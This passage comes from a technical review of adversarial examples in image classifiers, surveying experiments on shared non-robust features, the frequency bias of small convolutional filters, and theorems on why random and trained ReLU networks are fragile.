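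A second set of experiments tests more directly how far learners share features. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the filter was another ordinary ResNet-50, and 79.9% when the filter had been trained to resist changes of 1/16. Features that survive a slight perturbation are apparently more common across networks than the most fragile ones. Attacks showed the same pattern. Springer and colleagues tried to make networks of other architectures return a particular wrong class, and adversarial examples made for a slightly robust network worked far better than those made for an ordinary one, which were largely ineffective. The standard attacks that Nakkiran tried had transferred much better, but between networks with the same architecture.

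A pattern that withstands a change of 1/16 is still fragile at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 1/2. These widely shared patterns predict the label and an attacker can reverse them, so they fit the view that non-robust features belong to the data. The most fragile patterns fit that view less well, because they vary more from one network to the next.

### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

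If networks share some of what an attack exploits, averaging the perturbations from many networks should bring out the shared part and cancel the rest. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this with 270 networks of many architectures in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They made ten copies of each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and added a little random noise to every copy. They used every network to generate a perturbation for every copy, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counted as a success.

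The averages contain visible shapes. A perturbation made for a photograph of a shark shows the outline of a shark with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the animal. Menn and colleagues scaled up the averaged perturbations and showed them without the photographs. Twelve people judged each quarter of the set, choosing from the 20 classes. Excluding the highest and lowest scores in each group, participants named the original class 80.7% of the time for one of the attacks, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

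They did not run the human test on perturbations from a single network and instead used VGG-16, an image classifier that had not contributed to the averages. It identified the original class for 4.5–5.5% of the single-network perturbations, which is no better than guessing, and for 38–56% of the averaged ones, depending on the attack.

The averaged perturbations are also stronger attacks. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Changing every pixel value by 0.02 in the direction of a single network's perturbation reduced their accuracy to 63.3%, and using the direction of the averaged perturbation reduced it to 13.2%. Restricting the averaged perturbation to the object left 32% to 37% correct, depending on the attack, while restricting it to the background left 61% to 69%, even though the background is larger. The more effective changes are therefore on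 the object, but this does not show that their recognisable shape is what fools the networks, since any network that relies mainly on the object will be most sensitive to changes there.

Menn and colleagues suggest that their finding partly explains the mislabelled-image experiment, in that a new network learns the correct classes because the perturbations contain recognisable features of them. The human test doesn't establish this, because participants recognised the class the photograph already belonged to, while the explanation requires features of the class the attack targets. For targeted attacks, Menn and colleagues give only examples, such as a hen that gains a larger, redder crest when the target is a cock. They found that when the two classes are very different, such as a car and a snake, the networks' changes tend to cancel when averaged. Most pairs of classes in the mislabelled-image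 experiment are also very different, which makes them less favourable to the explanation.

The averaging shows that the part of a perturbation shared across networks follows the visible object. This fits the view that the networks all draw on the same photographs, but it would also happen if the 270 networks had similar priors, and the method cannot distinguish the two explanations. A single network's perturbation may still be unrecognisable even when the average is recognisable. The part that averaging removes is at least partly specific to the individual network.

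### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has varied either the images or the learner. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the mislabelled-image experiment on several biomedical datasets and finds useful non-robust features throughout, which extends the data account beyond everyday photographs. But the experiment uses the same architecture to make the perturbations and to learn from them, so it does not show that a different learner would use the same features. The new labels are also uncorrelated with the visible content, as in the random-target version, so faint robust features could contribute to the result.

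*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares ResNet-based networks trained on the same ImageNet images by different methods, with and without labels. The networks lose different amounts of accuracy under attack, and the one trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, consistently loses less than the others. This ranking largely persisted when the trained encoders were reused on other datasets with a new linear classifier. The rank correlation between the losses on ImageNet and on the new datasets was between 0.79 and 0.93 for three types of attack.

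These results suggest that non-robust features depend largely on the learner. The networks had access to the same photographs but differed in how fragile they became, and these differences persisted on new datasets. However, the study measures vulnerability, not whether one learner can pick up another's non-robust features. The reversed test of Li and colleagues is therefore still more direct evidence that different training methods extract different non-robust features from the same images.

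## Convolution and the preference for fine detail

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained different architectures on the same images, which is the most direct test so far of an architectural prior. They proposed that the small filters in most image networks bias training towards fine detail, and that this is one reason adversarial perturbations so often look like fine-grained noise. If they are right, the emphasis on high frequencies that Dai took as a sign of a non-human bias comes at least partly from the learner.

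### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness rises and falls across an image. In a row of 32 pixels, a single wave from dark to light and back has a frequency of one cycle per image. A pattern that switches between dark and light at every pixel has the highest possible frequency, 16 cycles per image. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a coefficient that gives its strength and position. Blurring a photograph removes high frequencies, which carry fine texture and sharp edges, and leaves low ones.

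The squared strengths of the waves add up to the squared L2 norm of the image, up to a constant factor. Researchers can therefore calculate what share of a perturbation's energy lies at each frequency.

### Convolution in a linear network

The hypothesis grew out of a theorem about networks much simpler than those in use. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Such a network computes a single score β · x no matter how many layers it has, where β contains one weight for each entry of the input x.

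They compared a fully connected network with a full-width convolutional network. In the first, every unit has its own weight for every input. In the second, each layer slides one filter, as wide as the whole input, across all positions, and a final fully connected layer produces the score. Both can represent every linear classifier, so any difference between the classifiers the networks learn must come from training.

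Suppose a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, and gradient descent drives the loss towards zero. The weights then keep growing, but their direction settles. For a fully connected network of any depth, β ends up pointing in the direction that minimises

‖β‖₂ subject to yₙ(β · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

For a full-width convolutional network with L layers, the constraint is the same, but the quantity that training favours keeping small is

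‖β̂‖_{2/L} = ( Σ |β̂ₖ|^{2/L} )^{L/2},

where the β̂ₖ are the Fourier coefficients of β. With two layers, this is the L1 norm of the coefficients. It favours functions that are sparse in frequency, meaning that they use only a few waves, and the preference becomes stronger with depth.

Convolution becomes multiplication after a Fourier transform, so each Fourier coefficient of β is the product of L coefficients, one from each layer. Gradient descent on these networks favours a small sum of squared weights. For a product of size b, the sum of the squared factors is smallest when each factor has size b^{1/L}, which gives a total of L · b^{2/L}.

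For example, suppose four frequencies are equally informative and the classifier's coefficients for them must add up to 1. The table leaves out the constant L.

| Network | Quantity to keep small | All weight on one frequency | Weight split equally over four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Σ \|β̂ₖ\|² | 1 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional, 2 layers | Σ \|β̂ₖ\| | 1 | 1 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | Σ \|β̂ₖ\|^{1/2} | 1 | 2 |

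The fully connected network spreads its weight across frequencies, the four-layer convolutional network is biased towards a single frequency, and the two-layer network has no bias either way until one frequency becomes more informative than the others. The earlier example of two classifiers that fit the same data showed the same contrast between L2 and L1 priors, but here the sparsity is in frequencies and comes from the architecture.

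For networks with more than two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training reaches a stationary point of this penalty, which may not be its minimum. They also assume a single output, one input channel and convergence in direction. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021) extends the analysis to inputs with several channels, such as the three colours of a photograph.

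Frequency sparsity makes a network robust to one kind of attack without adversarial training. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) considers an attacker who may change every Fourier coefficient of the input by up to a fixed amount. The largest shift in the score this attacker can cause is proportional to the sum of the |β̂ₖ|, the same sum that a two-layer linear convolutional network keeps small. The trained network is therefore as robust to this attacker as any linear classifier can be. The guarantee does not extend to the usual attack budgets, which limit changes to pixels.

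Nothing in the theorem favours high frequencies over low ones. A full-width network could satisfy it by relying on a few very broad patterns.

### Why a small filter spreads over frequencies

Practical networks use filters much smaller than the image, often only three pixels wide. Gunasekar and colleagues left that case open, and Caro and colleagues addressed it with the Fourier uncertainty principle. A wave with a single frequency extends across the whole image, so a filter that responds only to that frequency must be equally wide. A one-pixel filter responds equally to every frequency. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels blurs the image, but it still passes a third of the strength of a pattern that alternates at every pixel, since the average of +1, −1 and +1 is 1/3. An average over all 32 pixels of a row would cancel that pattern.

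In the version of the uncertainty principle that Caro and colleagues use, the share of a filter's L2 norm outside a chosen window and the share outside a chosen frequency band must add up to at least a fixed positive constant. If the filter fits inside a small window, some of its response must therefore lie outside any narrow band of low frequencies. They conclude that smaller filters push the whole network's learned weights towards high frequencies.

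That conclusion is stronger than the principle supports. The same inequality holds for a narrow band of high frequencies, so it implies that small filters are unselective, not that they prefer fine detail. The proof also has a gap in extending the result from one filter to a stack. It assumes that the stack's low-frequency share of energy is at most the product of its filters' shares, which is false for filters that blur. A three-pixel average has about 93% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range, so under this assumption two in succession would have at most about 86%. The actual share is about 99%, because blurring twice removes more detail than blurring once. The claim that small filters favour fine detail therefore depends on the experiments.

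### Four architectures on the same images

Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, in linear and non-linear versions, with one or three hidden layers. They attacked each network with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, then averaged the Fourier spectra of the perturbations over the test images.

| Network | What each unit sees | Same weights at every position | Perturbations |
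|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Whole image | No | Spread over many frequencies |
| Full-width convolutional | Whole image | Yes | Concentrated in fewer frequencies |
| Locally connected | Small patch | No | Less high-frequency energy than with small filters, especially in deep networks |
| Small-filter convolutional | Small patch | Yes | Strong high-frequency content, more so with depth |

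The full-width networks behaved as the theorem predicts, even though the theorem assumes two separable classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. In the linear versions, the absolute Fourier coefficients of a perturbation added up to about 506 for a fully connected network with one hidden layer and 504 with three. For full-width convolution, the sum was 376 with one hidden layer and 265 with three.

Small-filter networks have smaller filters than full-width networks and, unlike locally connected networks, use the same weights at every position. Neither of the other two types shows the same high-frequency bias, so small filters and shared weights both seem necessary for it. This is another reason to doubt that the uncertainty principle fully explains the bias, because the units of a locally connected network cover patches just as small. The linear networks all classified between 35% and 41% of ordinary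 test images correctly, so large differences in accuracy do not explain the difference in bias.

In theory, the perturbation for a linear network should closely follow the learned weights, but the rank correlation between their spectra was only 0.24 to 0.35. For non-linear networks, it was 0.28 to 0.50. Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs to use only some of the directions to which a network is sensitive.

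A later, peer-reviewed version of this work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and found that the share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights fell as the filters grew. The trend was steeper in networks with three hidden layers than in those with one. A steady trend across filter widths is harder to attribute to an incidental difference between architectures than a difference between two networks would be.

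### A cue hidden in the images

Perturbations show what a network is sensitive to after training on ordinary photographs, but nobody can list the useful patterns in those photographs. Caro and colleagues therefore added patterns they knew. For each CIFAR-10 class, they drew one random pattern, confined it to a band of low, medium or high frequencies, and put it in every training and test image of that class. A network that detects these patterns can classify every image without using the object. The researchers made the high-frequency patterns a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency ones, to match the patterns to the signal-to-noise ratio in each band.

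The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three layers.

| Network | No cue | Low-frequency cue | Medium-frequency cue | High-frequency cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41% | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolutional | 40.1% | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small-filter convolutional | 42.5% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

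Every network learned the low-frequency cue, but only the small-filter network made full use of the high-frequency one. The fully connected network gained almost nothing from the high-frequency cue, although some setting of its weights would have used it as well as the small-filter network did. Depth mattered a great deal, since a small-filter network with one layer reached only 53.6%.

The planted cue is a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the label and an attacker could overwrite it with a tiny change. Ilyas and colleagues assumed that a classifier uses any useful feature available. In this experiment, the architecture determined whether the feature was available, although the data always contained it. That is strong evidence for an architectural prior. It is less clear whether the prior is a lasting preference or a difference in learning speed. The results are test accuracies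 after limited training, and a fully connected network might find the cue eventually.

Caro and colleagues also tested the preference for sparsity in a variant that included non-linear networks. They scattered the cue over a random 20% or 10% of all frequencies. Going from 20% to 10% lowered the accuracy of a non-linear fully connected network from 59.6% to 54.9% and raised the accuracy of a non-linear full-width network from 79.5% to 87.2%. This is what the theorem would predict if it held beyond linear networks. Non-linear small-filter networks scored about 98% in both cases.

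### Digits and the role of the data

CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with 100 classes, gave the same results as CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the architectures produced no visible difference in the frequencies of the perturbations, which Caro and colleagues attribute to handwritten digits having hardly any useful high-frequency information. In the 2024 version, photographs of house numbers followed the CIFAR-10 pattern, but Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, did not, like MNIST.

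So a bias towards fine detail has little effect unless the data contain fine detail worth learning. Caro and colleagues state in the 2024 abstract that convolution produces higher-frequency attacks "independently of the training dataset". That claim is too strong given these two exceptions. Their results fit better with an interaction in which the fragile patterns come from the data and the architecture affects which ones the network learns.

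Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argued in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend only on the dataset. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. For ordinary networks, the most influential frequencies were high on CIFAR-10 but low to medium on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. Shrinking the larger images did not remove the difference.

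They also trained networks on images with some frequencies missing. Removing 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the range lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. On the other datasets, unlike CIFAR-10, removing most of the frequencies in the highest quarter had little or no effect. The common view of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise is thus largely a result of the popularity of CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs.

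However, Maiya and colleagues based their finding that architecture did not matter on only two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are both convolutional and use small filters. They mainly varied the data, while Caro and colleagues mainly varied the architecture, so the two sets of results are compatible. On ImageNet, Caro and colleagues found that perturbations for convolutional networks had lower frequencies than on CIFAR-10, but still higher frequencies than those for other architectures. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also concludes that both the data and the model matter. When a model was made to rely more on low frequencies, its perturbations shifted towards low frequencies too.

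### Different perturbations, same vulnerability

If small shared filters cause the high-frequency bias, an architecture without them should lack it. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and updates each list using information from all the others. Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18. They stopped training the ResNet when it reached the transformers' accuracy of about 80%. This was a sensible control because the perturbations that fool a ResNet-18 shift to higher frequencies as it trains.

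The transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies. Smaller patches brought back some of the fine detail, as smaller filters do. The first layer of a standard transformer still applies the same weights to every patch, which amounts to a convolution. When Caro and colleagues gave each patch position its own weights, the perturbations shifted further toward low frequencies.

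Caro and colleagues wrote that larger filters and transformers reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each of the 18 networks they tested on CIFAR-10, including every transformer. Because every network failed at this budget, the test cannot show smaller differences in robustness, but it does rule out small filters as the main reason ordinary networks are vulnerable.

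Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, blurred adversarial images and then gradually restored their detail to find which frequencies cause the errors. With only the lowest frequencies present, convolutional networks were as accurate on adversarial CIFAR-10 images as on equally blurred ordinary ones. As more detail returned, their accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40%, then fell to 0%. Three transformers were 10 to 20 points less accurate on the blurred adversarial images than on blurred ordinary ones, and their accuracy also ended at 0%. Blurring therefore protects a convolutional network somewhat, though it greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and it protects a transformer less.

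Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are also vulnerable at both low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks restricted to either range were highly effective at a budget of 8/255, as were unrestricted attacks.

### Steering networks away from fine detail

A network's frequency preference could still contribute to its vulnerability, in which case changing the preference directly should make the network more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, after finding that robustness correlated with frequency preference in convolutional networks that an earlier project had trained to match activity in regions of the human visual cortex. The more robust of these networks relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and on a middle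 band of 28 to 56 cycles, and less on the band above that. The rank correlation between robustness and reliance on the middle band was 0.98.

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to have the same frequency preferences without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside a chosen band, so that only that band still carried usable structure. Steering networks towards the middle band did not make them more robust, and sometimes made them less so. Steering them towards low frequencies helped modestly, even though it changed their frequency preferences far more than matching brain activity had. Reliance on coarser patterns thus seems to be mostly a by-product of whatever made the brain-matched networks robust. This is a reason to be cautious about all the correlational evidence on frequency, including the inference that a network is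 fragile because it uses fine detail.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a smaller result that supports the same conclusion. Training a convolutional network with a different signal, by distillation, gave it smoother first-layer filters and better resistance to high-frequency noise. The paper reports an advantage over the baseline under adversarial attack for perturbation budgets of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Convolution therefore does not determine a network's frequency preference, but weakening that preference adds only a little robustness.

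Adversarial training can also shift a network's weakness from high frequencies to low ones. Maiya and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it left networks more vulnerable to low-frequency attacks than to high-frequency ones. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes similar findings from other teams. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, however, Maiya and colleagues saw no such reversal, and adversarial training improved robustness across the whole frequency range.

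### Fair comparisons with transformers

Several early studies reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, and attributed this to convolutional networks' reliance on high frequencies. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) contrasts these studies with others that found the two architectures equally vulnerable.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that earlier work had compared networks of different sizes with different training procedures. Using a unified set-up, it found that convolutional networks could easily match transformers under adversarial attack if trained with the transformers' recipes. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes many early claims to comparisons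 between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. It also reports that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training, which can collapse without careful preparation, and more sensitive to small shifts in the positions of the waves that make up an image.

The *RobustART* benchmark (2021) also used aligned training but reached the opposite result. Transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial perturbations and less robust to natural noise. *RobustART* also found that data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, usually lowers adversarial robustness. The ranking may therefore depend on which training recipe the networks share.

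The evidence for the prior account is therefore mixed. Architecture clearly changes which perturbations work, but the robustness gap between transformers and convolutional networks is small enough for the training recipe to erase or reverse it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) observes that comparisons of the two architectures are largely empirical and do not analyse how attention affects what a network learns. They therefore provide little evidence about causes, and no explanation comparable to the one Gunasekar and colleagues gave for linear convolution.

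## What theorems show about untrained and trained networks

A network could be vulnerable to adversarial examples at random initialization, or training could make it vulnerable. Experiments on trained networks cannot show which is the case. Theorems can address the two stages separately, though mostly for small networks and artificial data.

Most of these theorems concern ReLU networks. A ReLU unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called its threshold, and returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sign of the network's output gives the class. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker has an L2 budget, and an input has d values and a Euclidean length of about √d, so a typical value is about 1 in size.

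### Networks with random weights

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of k units,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x).

Here ψ is the activation function, each entry of the weights wₗ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random. They proved that, with high probability, a single step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output:

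sign f(x + η∇f(x)) ≠ sign f(x), with ‖η∇f(x)‖ ≤ C.

The constant C depends on the required probability but not on d. The perturbation is therefore about √d times shorter than the input.

The proof compares the function's value with its slope. The output f(x) is about 1 in size, because the randomly signed contributions mostly cancel. The gradient also has length about 1, and it barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d. The function is therefore almost linear around x, and a step of constant length is enough to reach zero. For random networks, this confirms the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

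For ReLU units, the typical height and slope are equal, and half of all inputs lie within about 0.67 of a sign change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image's length divided by √d is its root-mean-square pixel value, which is about 0.5 at medium brightness. Under the theorem, the perturbations are therefore roughly as large as the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, which is also 0.5.

The result for ReLU units requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. In simulations with one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the output's sign for every sampled input once d and k exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

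The first result of this kind covered deeper networks that narrow from layer to layer. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, they proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, almost always changes the sign within a distance of

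Õ(‖x‖/√d),

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to far fewer can produce a change in any output direction from a modest change in its input. It keeps this property when inactive ReLU units remove some of its columns. The gradient therefore cannot become small anywhere near x, while the output is small enough for a short path to reach zero.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) drops the requirement that layers get narrower with depth, for networks of constant depth whose widths are polynomially related. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) allows other activation functions. Daniely and Schacham also conjectured an analogous result for convolutional networks. A 2025 paper by Daniely studies this question, as does *Most Convolutional Networks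 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

These theorems hold for any distribution of inputs, including distributions that some other classifier could handle robustly, so, as Daniely and Schacham stress, the fragility comes from the network. But an untrained network has not learned correct answers that a perturbation could change, and the prior account concerns the functions that networks are biased toward among those that fit the data. Daniely and Schacham also attacked networks trained to distinguish even digits from odd ones. With images scaled to a length of 28, they found adversarial examples a few units away from most images. This result is consistent with the theorem, but training could have produced the same fragility in some other way.

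### Starting weights and image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, linked the two stages more directly. For a small L-infinity budget ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss L by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where the L1 norm adds up the absolute slopes for all d input values. They proved that in a ReLU network with standard starting weights,

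‖∇ₓL‖₁ ∝ √d.

The theorem assumes that the weights are random and independent, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and that half of the units are inactive. It covers fully connected and convolutional networks of any depth, but not networks with residual connections, such as ResNets.

The proof expresses the gradient as a sum over all paths from an input value to the output. A wider network has more paths, but its starting weights are smaller by exactly enough to compensate, so the gradient's size depends only on the number of inputs, not on the network's shape. This corrects the linear argument, in which the score shifts by εmn for n inputs with weights of size m. With standard starting weights, m is proportional to 1/√n, so the shift grows as √n, not as n.

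To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same, but the networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as the images grew. The summed slopes increased in proportion to √d, which is eight times larger at 256 pixels per side than at 32.

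This is good evidence for the prior account. Copying pixels adds no information about the label. A network that first averaged each block of copies would be exactly as robust to L-infinity attacks on the large images as on the small ones, so the extra fragility must come from the learner.

A simple mechanism could explain this. Copies of the same pixel never differ in the training images, just as the second value was always 0 in the earlier example of a feature and its twin. Gradient descent changes the weights of a fully connected first layer only by adding multiples of training images, so it never removes the random starting weights that respond to differences between copies. An attacker can exploit those weights. Adversarial training supplies images in which the copies do differ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually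 removed it, although accuracy had started to fall by then.

They also found that, as training continued, the slopes shrank on training images but grew on test images. They suggest that, away from the training images, networks may tend to return to their initial slopes.

A steeper loss does not always mean more errors, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the slope without changing any predicted label. Enlarging an image by copying pixels is different from adding real detail. On a 12-class set made from ImageNet, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on full-size images than on shrunken ones, so higher resolution can also help.

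### Where gradient descent ends up

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that training can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow on m points xᵢ of length √d with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1.

Their proof starts from a known theorem about implicit bias. Once such a network N classifies every training point correctly, the direction of its weights settles under the usual losses, as in the linear networks of Gunasekar and colleagues. The final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem

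minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where θ lists all the weights and thresholds. Every minimum considered here meets these conditions, but some other points do too. In the earlier example of two classifiers that fit the same data, the L2 prior kept the weights of a linear function small. This one keeps the parameters of a whole network small, which can favour quite different functions.

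Vardi and colleagues then proved two things.

- **A robust network exists.** If no two points have an inner product larger than c · d in absolute value, for some c below 1, a network with one hidden unit per point fits all the labels. Changing its answer on any training point takes a perturbation longer than (1 − c)√d / 4.
- **Gradient flow finds a fragile one.** Suppose that m is at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two points in absolute value, and that each class contains at least a fixed share of the points. Then every network that meets the first-order conditions gives the wrong label at xᵢ − yᵢz for every training point, where z = η Σ yᵢxᵢ for some positive η and ‖z‖ = O(√(d/m)).

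The conditions require each unit's weights to be a weighted sum of training points. Moving a positive point in the direction opposite to Σ yᵢxᵢ therefore lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. Some units with negative output weights may be inactive at first, so the proof uses a perturbation large enough to bring them all to their activation threshold, then extends it until the output has fallen from 1 to −1.

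The result holds for any width and any starting weights if training reaches a perfect fit. The perturbation z depends only on the training set, so the same z works on every network that gradient flow could reach and, with at most a change of sign, on every training point. Two observed properties of adversarial examples, that they transfer between networks and that a single perturbation can work on many images, therefore follow from the training algorithm and the data.

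For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the limit on m allows about 1,000 exactly orthogonal points but only about eight random ones. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, however, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on as many as d^1.5 random points, or about 31,600 when d = 1,000. At least 92% of the points lay at or near the minimum margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of all those points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

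The labels in these experiments were random, so the points contained no useful features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and the networks were memorising the labels. But memorising alone does not explain the fragility, because the robust network memorises the same labels.

### Why small weights can mean a fragile function

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing two networks on orthogonal points, one with a threshold on every unit and one without. The table adds a network with one unit per class. The numbers are for 1,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, with half the points in each class. All three networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training point. The middle column gives the smallest sum of squares with which the units described can produce each function.

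| Network | Sum of squared weights and thresholds | L2 change that flips a label |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, with thresholds | 2,001 | 39.2 |
| One unit per point, no thresholds | 36 | 2.5 |
| One unit per class, no thresholds | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The first network is as robust as a classifier can be, since 39.2 is half the distance between two training points. Its thresholds keep each unit inactive until an input comes close to that unit's training point, but they require larger weights to produce the same output. Without thresholds, the units for all other points are close to activating, so an attacker can slightly activate 500 opposing units, whose effects add up.

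Combining units reduces the total parameter size even further. The sum of 500 orthogonal points is only √500, or about 22, times as long as one of them, so one unit can serve a whole class with a fraction of the total parameter size of 500 units. But that unit responds to movement in all 500 directions. The preference for small parameters therefore favors the non-robust network over the robust one by a factor of more than 1,000.

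### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over a network's weights, updates it to a posterior distribution that gives more probability to weights consistent with the training data, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior. If fragility to adversarial examples were an accident of individual networks, averaging might remove it.

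Averaging untrained networks does not make them more robust to adversarial examples. Up to scale, the average of N random networks with k hidden units each is one random network with Nk hidden units, so the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues also applies to the average if Nk is not exponentially large. Averaging reduces the function's slope and output by the same factor, so the distance from an input to a change of sign stays the same.

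In the setting of Vardi and colleagues, averaging the networks that gradient flow produces doesn't prevent adversarial examples either. The same perturbation of a positive training point brings every such network's output to −1 or below, so any weighted average of the outputs is too. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues found in practice that their ensemble of twelve networks remained vulnerable.

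A full posterior is harder to analyse because it also gives some probability to robust networks, and how much depends on the prior. A common prior is a normal distribution for each weight, under which the probability density falls as the sum of squared weights rises. This gives the robust network in the table a much lower density than the fragile ones. But the posterior average also depends on how many settings of the weights produce each function, and these theorems don't establish that number. Bayesian averaging could therefore help in some cases, but it doesn't generally cancel a weakness that most of the averaged networks share.

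### New inputs from the same clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem of Vardi and colleagues from perturbations of training points to perturbations of new inputs. The data form k clusters, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. Each input is a cluster centre μⱼ of length √d plus normal noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, and there cannot be too many clusters.

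With at least k ln²(d) training points, the following hold with high probability.

- Gradient flow that reaches a small enough training loss converges to a network with very low error on new inputs.
- A network exists that is just as accurate and whose label changes only under a perturbation longer than √d / 8.
- The network that gradient flow reaches changes its label on almost every new input under a perturbation along Σ yⱼμⱼ of length O(√(d/k)), if each class has a fixed share of the clusters.

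The robust network gives each cluster its own unit, so its output at a given input is sensitive to movement in only one cluster's direction. The trained network's output is sensitive to all k directions at once, much like that of a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. For the same output, the trained network's slope is about √k times steeper, so the perturbation needed to change the classification is about √k times shorter.

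Error alone can't explain adversarial examples in this setting, because the labels contain no noise, the network generalises almost perfectly, and the theorem still holds when the training set is very large. Another learner can also succeed on the same data. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is accurate, and that changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

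The data account is partly true here as well. The sum of the input's inner products with each yⱼμⱼ predicts the label of almost every new input, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) reverses the prediction. This makes the sum a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The data contain enough robust information to classify almost every input correctly without this feature, but gradient flow still produces a network that relies on it.

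### How the network comes to average

Frei and colleagues describe where training ends, while *Feature Averaging* follows the steps that lead there under ordinary gradient descent over a finite time. The data are k clusters with exactly orthogonal centres and noise of standard deviation 1. The output weights are fixed, positive for half of the hidden units and negative for the other half, and training adjusts all the other parameters.

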